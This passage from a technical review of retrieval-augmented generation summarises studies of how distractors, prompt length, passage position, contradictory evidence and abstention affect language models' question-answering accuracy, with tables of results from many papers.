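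Two other papers fit that idea. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) keeps the evidence the same and adds irrelevant text to lengthen the prompt from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Accuracy fell substantially on HotpotQA, which requires combining two facts, and stayed fairly stable on SQuAD. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) offers a possible reason. With a few hundred tokens of distracting text in the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 18% less reasoning before answering, and 50% less with much longer prompts. In a test on 30 mathematics problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones.

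Liu's results support the other half of the title, that competition is expensive, mainly for sentences that contradict the evidence. When Liu filled the prompt with sentences of the same form as the evidence, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In the shorter prompts, where Liu could separate the causes, nearly all the loss came from sentences that gave a different code for the river. Nothing in a prompt with such a sentence shows which code is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. When the similar sentences gave codes only for other things, the models were still right 97% to 100% of the time.

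*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation. Its most harmful distractors repeat the evidence sentence with a different number. Accuracy fell to 67% when one of the fifty distractors was of this kind and to 33% when two were, roughly what guessing among two or three numbers would give. Distractors about a "backup code" left accuracy at 100%. Both papers therefore measure the effect of contradictions, and their tasks are too easy to show how ordinary distractors affect accuracy.

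### Long prompts with many distractors

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) studied prompts of up to 128,000 tokens on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA. They put one gold passage in each prompt and filled the rest with a mixture of hard distractors from BM25 and milder text, either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated filler sentence. They kept the length fixed so that only the share of hard distractors varied.

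In tests of Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, prompts mixed hard distractors with milder text made of repeated sentences. Raising the share of hard distractors from 0% to 10% caused 58% of the accuracy loss seen with a prompt full of them. If every distractor did equal harm, the figure would be 10%. But 10% of such a prompt is about 100 passages, so the result doesn't show that one or two distractors are enough to cause most of the loss.

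The researchers then shortened the prompts to test the effect of filtering. In one series, they started at 131,000 tokens with 80% hard distractors and removed only hard distractors. In the other, they started with 20% hard distractors and removed only random passages. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B improved about equally in both series until the prompt shrank to 47,000 tokens. Below that, removing hard distractors helped more, because almost none were left by the end.

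The series that removed only random passages is more informative, because accuracy rose while the number of hard distractors stayed the same. Random passages therefore harm these models at this scale, although 14 of them lowered the accuracy of similar models by at most 2.5 points in tests by Mazuryk and colleagues. Gao and colleagues attribute the gain to shorter text. But each passage had only 100 to 150 tokens, so removing 80,000 tokens also removed more than 500 documents, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of text length and document count.

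Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers more models, 18 in all, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma sells a retrieval database, so evidence that long prompts are unreliable helps its business, though it has published its test code. Its researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked the models about it. In one example, the hidden sentence was about a college classmate's best writing tip, to write every week.

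Chroma kept the question and the sentence containing the answer the same while lengthening the surrounding text. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the sentence resembled the question less. Chroma attributes this to length alone, but it had chosen sentences on common themes of the surrounding text. One was a writing tip placed among essays that contain a lot of other writing advice, so a longer prompt may also have contained more distractors.

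They next added distractors, such as a college professor's advice to write every day. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm increased with the length of the prompt. Length and content therefore interact, and a model that rejects a distractor in a short prompt may be misled by it in a long one.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, keeping the words and length the same. The models did better on average with the shuffled version. Length alone cannot explain that difference, and Chroma offers no firm explanation for it.

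The last relevant test used 306 questions about long chat histories. Every model did much better with about 300 tokens of relevant text than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. This comparison changes length, distractors and the amount of separate material at once. For the Claude models, much of the gap came from declining to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the dates it needed were not in the history, although they were.

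### Short gold passages

The size of the gold passage, the one that contains the answer, also matters. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) varied its length while keeping the distractors fixed at about 20,000 tokens. For Natural Questions, the small version was one sentence, the medium version was the paragraph around it, and the large version also included up to four paragraphs on either side. The study also used biomedical and mathematical questions.

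All seven models did better with larger gold passages. On the biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 48% with the small version, 62% with the medium one and 73% with the large one. GPT-4o rose from 77% with the small version to 98% with the large one, and Llama 3.1 405B rose from 74% to 92%. Without distractors, these models scored at least 96% on the same questions with either the small or the large version, so the small passages contained enough information.

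Bianchi and colleagues point out that a larger gold passage also makes up a larger share of the prompt, so they can't tell whether its size or its share matters. Repetition may help too. In their biomedical example, the gene and its position appear three times in the large version and once in the small one.

This makes tests that vary the number of documents harder to interpret. When Levy and colleagues removed distractors, they lengthened the supporting documents, so some of the improvement could come from longer gold passages. Splitting documents into smaller chunks to fit more of them into the prompt also makes each gold passage shorter and easier to miss.

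### The size of each effect

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 or very small ones. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested newer models on BABILong, which scatters short facts about people and objects through text from books. Arjmandi kept every fact and removed only the surrounding text, until about a quarter of the prompt remained. The scores are the share of exactly correct answers.

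| Model | Full prompt | About a quarter of the prompt, all facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.325 | 0.429 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.725 | 0.733 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.933 | 0.950 |

The two weaker models improved clearly, but the gains for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were small enough to be due to chance. A quarter of the prompts had no filler to remove, so the average understates the gain on the rest, but the difference between the models is still large.

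*GraphNIAH* (2026) tests lengths of up to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length from 200,000 tokens upwards. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, which could be chance or a real decline. The kind of filler, such as essays, code or Wikipedia text, made little difference. Neither paper's filler was chosen to resemble an answer, so these results show that strong models tolerate length well, but they don't show how those models handle a long prompt full of hard distractors.

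For prompts of up to about 2,500 tokens, misleading content is the best-supported cause. A single hard distractor lowers small models' accuracy more than 14 random passages, even though the random passages add far more text and more documents. For small models given 50,000 tokens or more, the filtering experiment suggests that quantity matters about as much as content, unless nearly all the hard distractors are removed.

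It is still unclear whether the number of documents has an effect of its own, because the one experiment that varies it at a constant length also changes the content and the size of the gold passages. A cleaner test would divide a single text into more and more separately labelled documents without changing its wording.

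## Does it matter where the right passage sits in the prompt?

Position matters a lot in some experiments and hardly at all in others. When researchers move one relevant passage through a prompt of irrelevant ones, accuracy can change by about 3 to more than 20 points, depending mostly on which model is used. When the prompt holds a retriever's five or ten top-ranked passages, their order makes little difference. Order seems to matter more in very long prompts and on questions that need several facts.

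### The U-shaped curve of 2023

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) took 2,655 questions from Natural Questions and built prompts of 10, 20 or 30 short passages, with the question at the end. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the rest were the passages Contriever ranked highest among those that did not contain the answer. The researchers then varied the position of the answer passage. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo (the 16,000-token version) in percent.

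| Place of the answer passage | 10 passages | 20 passages | 30 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 76.9 | 75.7 | 73.4 |
| 5th | 61.0 | 57.3 | 55.1 |
| 10th | 62.5 | 54.1 | 50.5 |
| 15th | – | 55.4 | 50.9 |
| 20th | – | 63.1 | 51.8 |
| 25th | – | – | 54.9 |
| 30th | – | – | 63.7 |

Accuracy follows a U-shaped curve: it is high when the answer passage comes first, falls as the passage moves toward the middle, and partly recovers at the end. The same model scored 88.6% with the answer passage alone and 56.0% with no passages. In the 30-passage prompts, it did worse than with no passages when the answer passage was 5th, 10th, 15th, 20th or 25th.

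The table also shows how position could make a larger k harmful. The tenth passage is next to the question in a 10-passage prompt but deep inside a 30-passage one. When it holds the answer, going from 10 passages to 30 lowers accuracy by 12 points, compared with 3.5 points when the first passage holds the answer. Some of the 12 points must come from the extra text and distractors, but a longer list also has more middle positions. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader model handles only the first three and last three positions well. Then 4 of 10 positions are weak in the short prompt, and 24 of 30 in the long one.

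GPT-3.5 was an extreme case. With 20 passages, its accuracy varied by about 22 points depending on where the right passage sat. LongChat-13B's varied by 16 points, and Claude 1.3's and MPT-30B's by less than 5. GPT-4 scored higher than the others on a sample of 500 questions, but it still did better when the right passage was near the start or end of the prompt than when it was in the middle.

Liu and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The curve kept its shape when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, so the problem was not only telling similar passages apart. It also kept its shape when they shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random. Putting the question before the passages as well as after them changed little.

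"Lost in the Middle" found that, with ordinary retrieval, giving the reader model 50 passages instead of 20 still raised accuracy slightly, by about 1.5% for GPT-3.5 and 1% for Claude 1.3. A strong U-shaped effect of passage position in a controlled test therefore doesn't by itself mean that accuracy will fall as more passages are retrieved.

The U-shaped curve is also only one of several ways accuracy can vary with the answer passage's position. In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested every position in prompts of 5 and 10 passages. With five passages from Natural Questions and BM25 distractors, moving the answer passage from first to last lowered Llama 2 7B's score by 12.5% and raised Mixtral's by 6.8%. On HotpotQA, Llama 2 did best when the passage was in the middle. With random distractors, moving the passage from first to last changed the scores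 on Natural Questions by only 1% to 2%.

Llama 2 7B did best with the right passage at the end of the prompt in Liu and colleagues' 20-passage test, but at the beginning in Hutter and colleagues' 5-passage test on Natural Questions. The best position for a given model apparently depends on the prompt, so an accuracy curve measured with one prompt may not apply to another.

One proposed cause of the U-shaped curve is the mix of tasks in training. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, found that tasks requiring information from far back in a text make models favour the beginning, tasks that depend on recent text make them favour the end, and training on both produces the U shape. Results in *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) fit this account. Its training prompts put the answer passage in a random place among 20 shuffled passages, and the model learns to give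 the same answer it gave when it saw only that passage. This training flattened the curve in tests on models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

### Moving the best passages to the ends

If readers use the two ends of the prompt best, a cheap remedy is to put the highest-ranked passages there. Jin and colleagues proposed a rule for this in 2024. Out of k passages, the one with rank i goes to the place

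$$\text{Order}(d_i) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{i+1}{2} & \text{if } i \text{ is odd} \\[2mm] (k+1) - \dfrac{i}{2} & \text{if } i \text{ is even} \end{cases}$$

Odd-ranked passages fill the prompt from the front, and even-ranked passages fill it from the back. With six passages, the prompt lists them in the order 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2, followed by the question.

Jin and colleagues tested the reordering rule with Gemma-2-9B-Chat and Mistral-Nemo-12B on Natural Questions and PopQA, using passages from both e5 and BM25. The gain was negligible with few passages, but with many, the new order consistently beat the retriever's order. They suggest that longer prompts have both a stronger middle effect and more hard distractors that reordering can put in the middle.

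The rule's gain might come entirely from moving the second-best passage right next to the question. In the retriever's order, the two best passages are farthest from the question. Comparing the rule with a random shuffle would have helped to show whether the careful arrangement mattered.

### Why real rankings weaken the effect

*Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison with shuffled passages. It is the final version of their paper on how often retrieval pipelines return hard distractors. It begins with a controlled test like the one from 2023, with one relevant passage among weak distractors. Qwen 2.5 7B was the most position-sensitive of the four models tested, but its U-shaped accuracy curve was much shallower than GPT-3.5's. Moving the relevant passage changed its accuracy by up to 5 points. In five-passage prompts,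 accuracy ranged from 79.0% with the relevant passage second to 82.7% with it last.

A hard distractor was then placed at different positions in ten-passage prompts that had no relevant passage, so the model should have abstained. Its probability of answering anyway was 36% to 44% with the distractor near either end and 28% to 34% with it in the middle. The positions where a relevant passage helps more are also where a distractor does more harm.

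In one example, Qwen was asked when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The accepted answer, 2002 (the Salt Lake City Winter Games), is in the second of five passages. Another passage lists only the Summer Games the country has hosted, most recently Atlanta in 1996. Qwen answered 1996 when that passage was fifth and 2002 when it was third.

For the realistic test, Cuconasu and colleagues gave the readers the top five passages from BGE with a reranker, in five different orders:

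- ranked, with the best passage first and so farthest from the question
- reversed, with the best passage next to the question
- shuffled
- "strong places", with the best-ranked passages where the reader had made the best use of a relevant passage
- "safe places", with the best-ranked passages where a hard distractor had done the least harm

The table shows average accuracy in percent on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The no-passages column is the average of the paper's three separate scores.

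| Reader | No passages | Ranked | Reversed | Shuffled | Strong places | Safe places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.5 | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.1 | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.6 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.1 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

None of the orders differed significantly from shuffling. The paper repeats the test with other retrievers and with ten passages, bringing the total to about 60 comparisons with shuffling. Only one was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three.

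Cuconasu and colleagues argue that hard distractors share the top ranks with relevant passages, so a rule that moves top-ranked passages into favoured positions promotes both. In their controlled tests, Qwen scored 76.7% with the relevant passage in fifth place and a hard distractor in third, but 71.6% with the two swapped. The order made a difference of about 5 points, but the retriever gives both kinds of passage high scores, so sorting by score can't reliably put them in the better order.

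Other factors probably also reduce the measured effect of passage order. The top five often include more than one relevant passage, so one of them may be well placed in any order. Llama 3.3 70B could also already answer most of the questions without retrieval. Retrieval raised its score by only about 2 points, which left little room for order to matter, so its row is weak evidence either way. Qwen's row is more informative because passages raised its accuracy by about 25 points.

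Comparisons with the shuffle can hide a small pattern in these numbers. Across all the retrievers, readers and values of k, the reversed order beat the ranked order in 13 of 15 settings, by up to 2.8 points, and lost the other two by 0.13 points. The settings share the same questions, so the 13 wins are far from independent. Still, when the prompt ends with the question, putting the best passage last looks like a harmless default and may help a little.

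### Longer prompts and newer models

Cuconasu and colleagues tested only 5 and 10 passages, on questions with short factual answers. Jin and colleagues also found almost no benefit from reordering a few passages, so the two papers mostly agree where they overlap. Any disagreement concerns larger numbers of passages.

The order of the retrieved passages seems to matter for some models. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) compares the retriever's ranking with the average of three random orders in prompts of increasing length. The Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-1M models did better with the ranked order, and their advantage grew as the prompts got longer. Other models gave erratic results, and some did worse with the ranked order than with random orders.

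Banerjee and colleagues kept the prompt size and the available evidence fixed, and compared passages ordered by an embedding model with passages ordered by a reranker. The reranker put the necessary evidence closer to the top, and the models reading the prompts gave more correct answers, especially when the prompts were larger. But the models were each tested on at most 200 questions, so Gabín and colleagues' warning about small question sets applies.

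Other recent studies find no disadvantage for passages in the middle of the prompt. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions accurately wherever the relevant document was, even when the prompt nearly reached the model's input limit. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) measures how much each passage contributes to an answer. After the researchers shuffled the passages, contributions were spread evenly across positions for every reader model they tested. The steep curve measured in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how a current model will handle a simple lookup.

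### Questions that need two facts

When a question depends on two passages, the position of either one can lower accuracy. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, built prompts of 18 documents, two of which held the necessary facts. They divided each prompt into a beginning, middle and end of six documents each. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,246 questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA, which covers invented news events that no model could know from training.

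In the first test, both facts were in the same third of the prompt. Increasing the distance between them from one position to five typically changed accuracy by no more than about 3 points. Moving both from the beginning to the end lowered Ministral-8B's accuracy on MuSiQue by 14.7 points. The MuSiQue prompt puts the question before the documents, so the beginning was also nearest the question, which may be one reason accuracy was higher there.

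The second test put the two facts in different thirds. When one fact was in a strong third and the other in a weak one, accuracy dropped to about the level of the weaker third, rather than to halfway between the two. Zhang and colleagues call this the "Weakest Link Law".

Probability explains part of this. If a reader finds a fact at the beginning 90% of the time and one in the middle 60% of the time, it can't find both more than 60% of the time. But having one fact well placed helped surprisingly little compared with having both in the weak third. If the reader found each fact independently, it would find both 54% of the time in the mixed prompt and 36% of the time with both in the middle, so the mixed prompt should do clearly better.

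Raising k makes this worse. If only the first three and last three positions are strong, as in the earlier cutoff, and the evidence is placed at random, a single fact falls in a weak position 40% of the time with 10 passages and 80% with 30. With two facts, at least one falls in a weak position 67% of the time with 10 passages and 97% with 30. A real retriever does better than random placement, but the second fact often resembles the question less than the first and so ranks lower.

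To find out whether the readers overlooked the facts or failed to combine them, Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt naming the two documents that held the answer. On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points when the facts were in the tail, closing much of the gap with accuracy when they were at the beginning. So the readers could often combine the facts once they had found them. In real use, the right documents aren't known in advance, so the prompt can't include this hint. Naming the wrong documents lowered accuracy on MuSiQue.

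Letting the model reason before it answers may be more practical. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B in thinking mode scored at least as well with all 18 documents as with only the two necessary ones, although their appendix mentions some loss on MuSiQue. Llama 3.1 8B, which answered without reasoning first, fell from 40.5% with the two documents to an average of 23.3% with all 18. Qwen3-8B wrote about five times as much text in thinking mode as in its ordinary mode.

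## What happens when passages contradict each other or what the model already knows?

A model that answers a question correctly without retrieval will often answer it incorrectly when a retrieved passage states a wrong answer. When two passages contradict each other, the answer can depend on which comes first and on how many other passages repeat each claim. One or two passages are enough to cause either problem, even in a very short prompt.

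A contradiction between passages, or between a passage and what the model already knows, is called a knowledge conflict, which is different from distraction. The passage about the later English dub of *One Piece* is a distractor because it concerns a different broadcast. A passage saying that the series first aired on Cartoon Network in 2007 would contradict any source that gives the correct date of 2005. A careful reader can ignore the distractor, but must decide which date to believe.

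Papers often use "interference" for both problems. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), for example, applies the word to wrong, irrelevant and conflicting text. But the effects can differ greatly. In Liu's secret-code tests, contradictory sentences did far more harm than similar ones.

### How a larger k brings conflict

A conflict between passages requires at least two comparable statements about the same fact, according to the rules for scoring document sets in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026). Suppose someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, and the top passage gives 1963, for the basketball player. No other passage can contradict it if it is the only one retrieved, but a second might be about the professor Michael I. Jordan, born in 1956. Among k passages, k(k − 1)/2 pairs could disagree, which is 10 pairs for five passages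 and 190 for twenty. Actual conflicts are far rarer because most pairs don't concern the same fact, but adding passages can never remove a conflict.

A single passage can contradict the model's parametric knowledge. For example, the model may have learned that an event happened in 1963, while a lower-ranked passage dates it to 1998. If, for illustration, each passage had an independent 5% chance of contradicting what the model has learned, the chance of at least one contradiction would be 23% with 5 passages and 64% with 20.

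*Contradictions in Context* (2025), a study of health questions, concludes that documents of intermediate relevance are the most likely to contradict others. If so, conflict would increase as more chunks are retrieved. The evidence is weak, though. The largest group, 5,492 documents, had high contradiction scores and similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4. But that similarity range also had the most documents with low contradiction scores, so it may simply contain the most documents overall.

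The right response depends on why the passages disagree. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a prompt that separates complementary answers, differences of opinion, outdated information and misinformation. The response should combine complementary answers and usually leave out outdated or false ones. People find these categories hard to separate. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), annotators read the top ten Google results for each query. To tell complementary answers from conflicting opinions, they had to judge whether one person could plausibly agree with all the answers.

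### When a wrong passage meets a correct memory

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models abandon a correct answer. They used 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a passage containing the answer. They asked each question without the passage, then asked it again with the answer in the passage changed. The changes ranged from subtle to absurd. For example, they changed numbers to between a tenth and ten times their true value.

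In the table below, the first three columns of figures cover cases where the model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong. The last column covers the reverse. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Kept its correct answer | Gave the passage's wrong answer | Gave some other answer | Followed a correct passage when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
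| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

GPT-4o adopted wrong answers from passages about twice as often as Claude Opus, but the two models followed correct passages equally often. A model can therefore reject more wrong passages without rejecting more correct ones.

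Models followed the passage less often when its error was larger. Without a passage, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It changed its answer to match a passage that gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Models also followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their own answer. The rate fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject, for every 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its answer.

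Wu and colleagues also compared prompts containing one document with prompts containing five, choosing the four extra documents by embedding similarity. The first row of the table below shows accuracy with the correct passage in the prompt. The other rows cover cases where the model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong.

| Result (%) | GPT-4o, k = 1 | GPT-4o, k = 5 | Claude Opus, k = 1 | Claude Opus, k = 5 |
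|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a correct passage | 94.1 | 92.2 | 93.9 | 84.3 |
| Gave the passage's wrong answer | 58.2 | 38.3 | 28.7 | 23.7 |
| Kept its correct answer | 35.5 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 61.8 |
| Gave some other answer | 6.4 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 14.5 |

Here, retrieving more documents partly protected GPT-4o from wrong passages. With five documents, it kept its correct answer 18 percentage points more often when the passage was wrong, and its accuracy fell by only 2 points when the passage was right. Claude Opus also followed the wrong passage less often, but it mostly gave some other answer instead of keeping its correct one, and its accuracy fell by nearly 10 points when the passage was right.

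GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly without documents, so those 18 points amount to about 8 points across all questions when the passage is wrong. By this rough estimate, GPT-4o would gain from the extra documents if more than about 18% of the main passages were wrong. Claude Opus would gain only if nearly all of them were. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra documents sometimes confirmed the true answer or only drew attention away from the false one.

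### One edited statement

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, tested newer systems. They took a passage that supported the right answer, edited one statement so that it supported a wrong answer of the same type, and compared responses to the two versions. Their main measure, the misleading rate, is how often the model gave the planted wrong answer after reading the edited passage, counting only questions it had answered correctly without documents.

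The researchers used two instructions. The strict one told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed wrong. The soft one told it to prefer its own knowledge if the documents contradicted well-known facts. The table shows misleading rates for five of the fifteen systems on TriviaQA, averaged over three positions of the edited statement in the passage.

| System | Strict instruction (%) | Soft instruction (%) |
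|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3 | 26.0 |
| Search-R1 | 49.6 | 41.3 |

In one example, Llama 3 8B correctly answered "Tomb Raider" without documents. After reading the edited passage, it kept that answer under the soft instruction but switched to "Uncharted" under the strict one. The strict instruction raised the misleading rate by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 points across all fifteen systems, depending on the question set.

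Search-R1 is one of four models trained to search for information and use what they find. As a group, they had the highest rates, even under the soft instruction. The training may have made them rely too heavily on what they retrieve, but they differ from the other models in too many ways to be sure.

Some of the errors under the strict instruction occur because the models are doing what it says and trusting the documents. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the instruction also has a benefit, using 500 TriviaQA questions with Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. It raised the misleading rate by 14.0 points for Llama and 9.7 for Qwen. On questions that the models had failed without documents, the unedited passage corrected 70% to 73% of the answers under either instruction. The strict instruction therefore misled these two small models more often without measurably helping them. With the unedited passage,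 they gave the planted answer at most 0.3% of the time, so the edit clearly caused the errors.

GPT-5.6's rates are far below the 61% that GPT-4o showed in ClashEval, but the tests are too different to attribute the whole gap to better models. TriviaQA's questions cover fairly well-known facts, while ClashEval includes questions such as which census counted 35 people in the Iranian village of Lukhi. A model that answers such a question correctly without a retrieved passage may not have high confidence in its answer.

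### Why following the passage is often right

In the ClashEval tests, a correct passage raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 46.7% to 94.1%, and its accuracy on recent news from 8.8% to 97.1%. Without a passage, GPT-4o said that someone born in Simferopol was born in Kharkiv, but it answered correctly when given the passage. Facts also change after training. If a country moves its capital, a model that relies on what it learned in training will be wrong until someone retrains it.

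Let m be the probability that the model's own answer is right and p the probability that the passage is right. If the two are independent, the passage alone is right with probability p(1 − m), and the model alone with probability m(1 − p). Following the passage is the better choice when

$$p(1-m) > m(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > m$$

GPT-4o knows 47% of the answers. If we assume that passages are right 90% of the time, cases where only the passage is right are about ten times as common as cases where only the model is right. For a model that knows 95% of the answers, following the same passages whenever they disagree with it would do more harm than good. Always following the passage therefore makes sense for obscure or recent facts, but not for facts the model knows well.

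ClashEval includes cases where only the passage is right, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every passage. Rejecting more false passages can also mean rejecting more correct ones, as happened when Wu and colleagues chose between GPT-4o's answers with and without the passage by comparing the model's calibrated confidence in each. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate of keeping the model's own wrong answer despite a correct passage also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

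### Several answers in one prompt

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a data set that combines ambiguity, misinformation and noise. It has 500 questions about names that several people or things share. On average, each question has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer. The other documents either contain a false answer that the researchers substituted for the true one, or are irrelevant or of poor quality.

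For the Michael Jordan question, a good response gives both 1963 and 1956, says which person each year belongs to, and leaves out the planted 1998. Simple rules fail here because choosing the most frequent answer omits the professor's year, and listing every answer includes the false date.

A response counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and no false one. The table gives scores in percent. It also includes AmbigDocs, which tests ambiguity alone, and FaithEval, where each question has one right answer but some documents support a wrong one.

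| Model | RAMDocs, no documents | RAMDocs, all documents | AmbigDocs, all documents | FaithEval, all documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8 | 32.6 | 54.2 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2 | 20.6 | 41.2 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 25.0 | 51.5 | 21.0 |

The RAMDocs results look worse than they are because a response that gives only one of two valid answers scores zero. Even so, documents helped a great deal when the main problem was ambiguity. On FaithEval, contradictory documents lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 31.0 with no documents to 21.0.

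Two further tests with Llama 3.3 70B bear more directly on how many documents to retrieve. Each used 200 questions with two valid answers. In one, Wang and colleagues kept one document supporting the first answer and increased the number supporting the second from one to three. The score fell by up to 8%, even though every document was true and relevant, and precision@k was therefore perfect throughout. The model tended to leave out the answer that had only one document.

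In the other test, two valid answers had one document each, and the researchers added one to three documents promoting a false answer. The score fell by 46%. Even five documents make a short prompt, so length is unlikely to explain the drop. When three documents supported the false answer, it also had more support than either valid answer. Having separate copies of the model each read one document and then debate raised Llama's RAMDocs score only slightly, from 32.6 to 34.4.

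### The same two documents in reverse order

When a prompt contains both a right and a wrong document, their order can determine the model's answer. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. They tested six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of them and the average for all six.

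| Model | No documents | Correct only | Wrong only | Correct, then wrong | Wrong, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.3 | 82.8 | 34.2 | 70.5 | 61.5 |
| Phi-4 | 81.8 | 92.0 | 44.2 | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 95.2 | 56.2 | 91.1 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2 | 94.5 | 36.5 | 83.6 | 81.5 |
| Average of six | 82.4 | 91.6 | 42.5 | 82.5 | 71.4 |

Reversing the order of the documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models did better with the correct document first, but for Qwen3.5-9B the difference was small enough to be due to chance. That model was still vulnerable to false evidence, as its accuracy fell by about 51 points when it was given only the wrong document, the largest drop in the table.

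In these results, adding a wrong document to a correct one lowers average accuracy by 9.1 points, while adding a correct document to a wrong one raises it by 28.9 points. A second, contradictory document therefore helps on average unless the first is correct more than about 76% of the time. As with irrelevant passages, a larger k is riskier when the retriever's top result is already good.

The advantage of the first document may not hold with other prompts. In the 500-question check from *RAG-Stress*, Qwen3-8B followed the edited passage most often when it came last. The other passages in that check were unrelated and gave no competing answer. Both tests put the question before the documents, so the question's position does not explain the difference.

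The models' confidence was little help in identifying wrong answers. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of 1.000 with the correct document first and 0.000 with the wrong one first. The documents in this example conflict less clearly than their labels imply. The "correct" page credits exercise with raising HDL cholesterol and lowering triglycerides, while the "wrong" one says only that exercise doesn't lower cholesterol directly. A person might reasonably have explained this difference, but the test allowed only yes or no.

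### Answering without enough evidence

If the documents leave a contradiction unresolved or omit the answer, it may be best for the model to abstain from answering. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how often models abstain when they should. They call a prompt's context sufficient if it supports at least one plausible, definite answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

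The definition does not require the answer to be true. An edited passage from *RAG-Stress* would count as sufficient, since it clearly supports an answer. Contradictory passages may be insufficient if nothing in them shows which to believe.

A model can apply the definition while a system is running because the definition does not depend on the true answer. The automatic rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro given instructions and one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 81% for checking whether the accepted answer appears in the text. The researchers also used FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper model that was right 88% of the time. FLAMe reads the text in 1,600-token pieces and labels the whole text sufficient if any piece is, so it would miss a contradiction between two pieces.

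Giving models documents often made them abstain less. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this drop is desirable, because documents supply answers the models lacked. The table shows the more worrying cases, the 52 human-labelled questions with insufficient context.

| Model | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
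|---|---|---|---|
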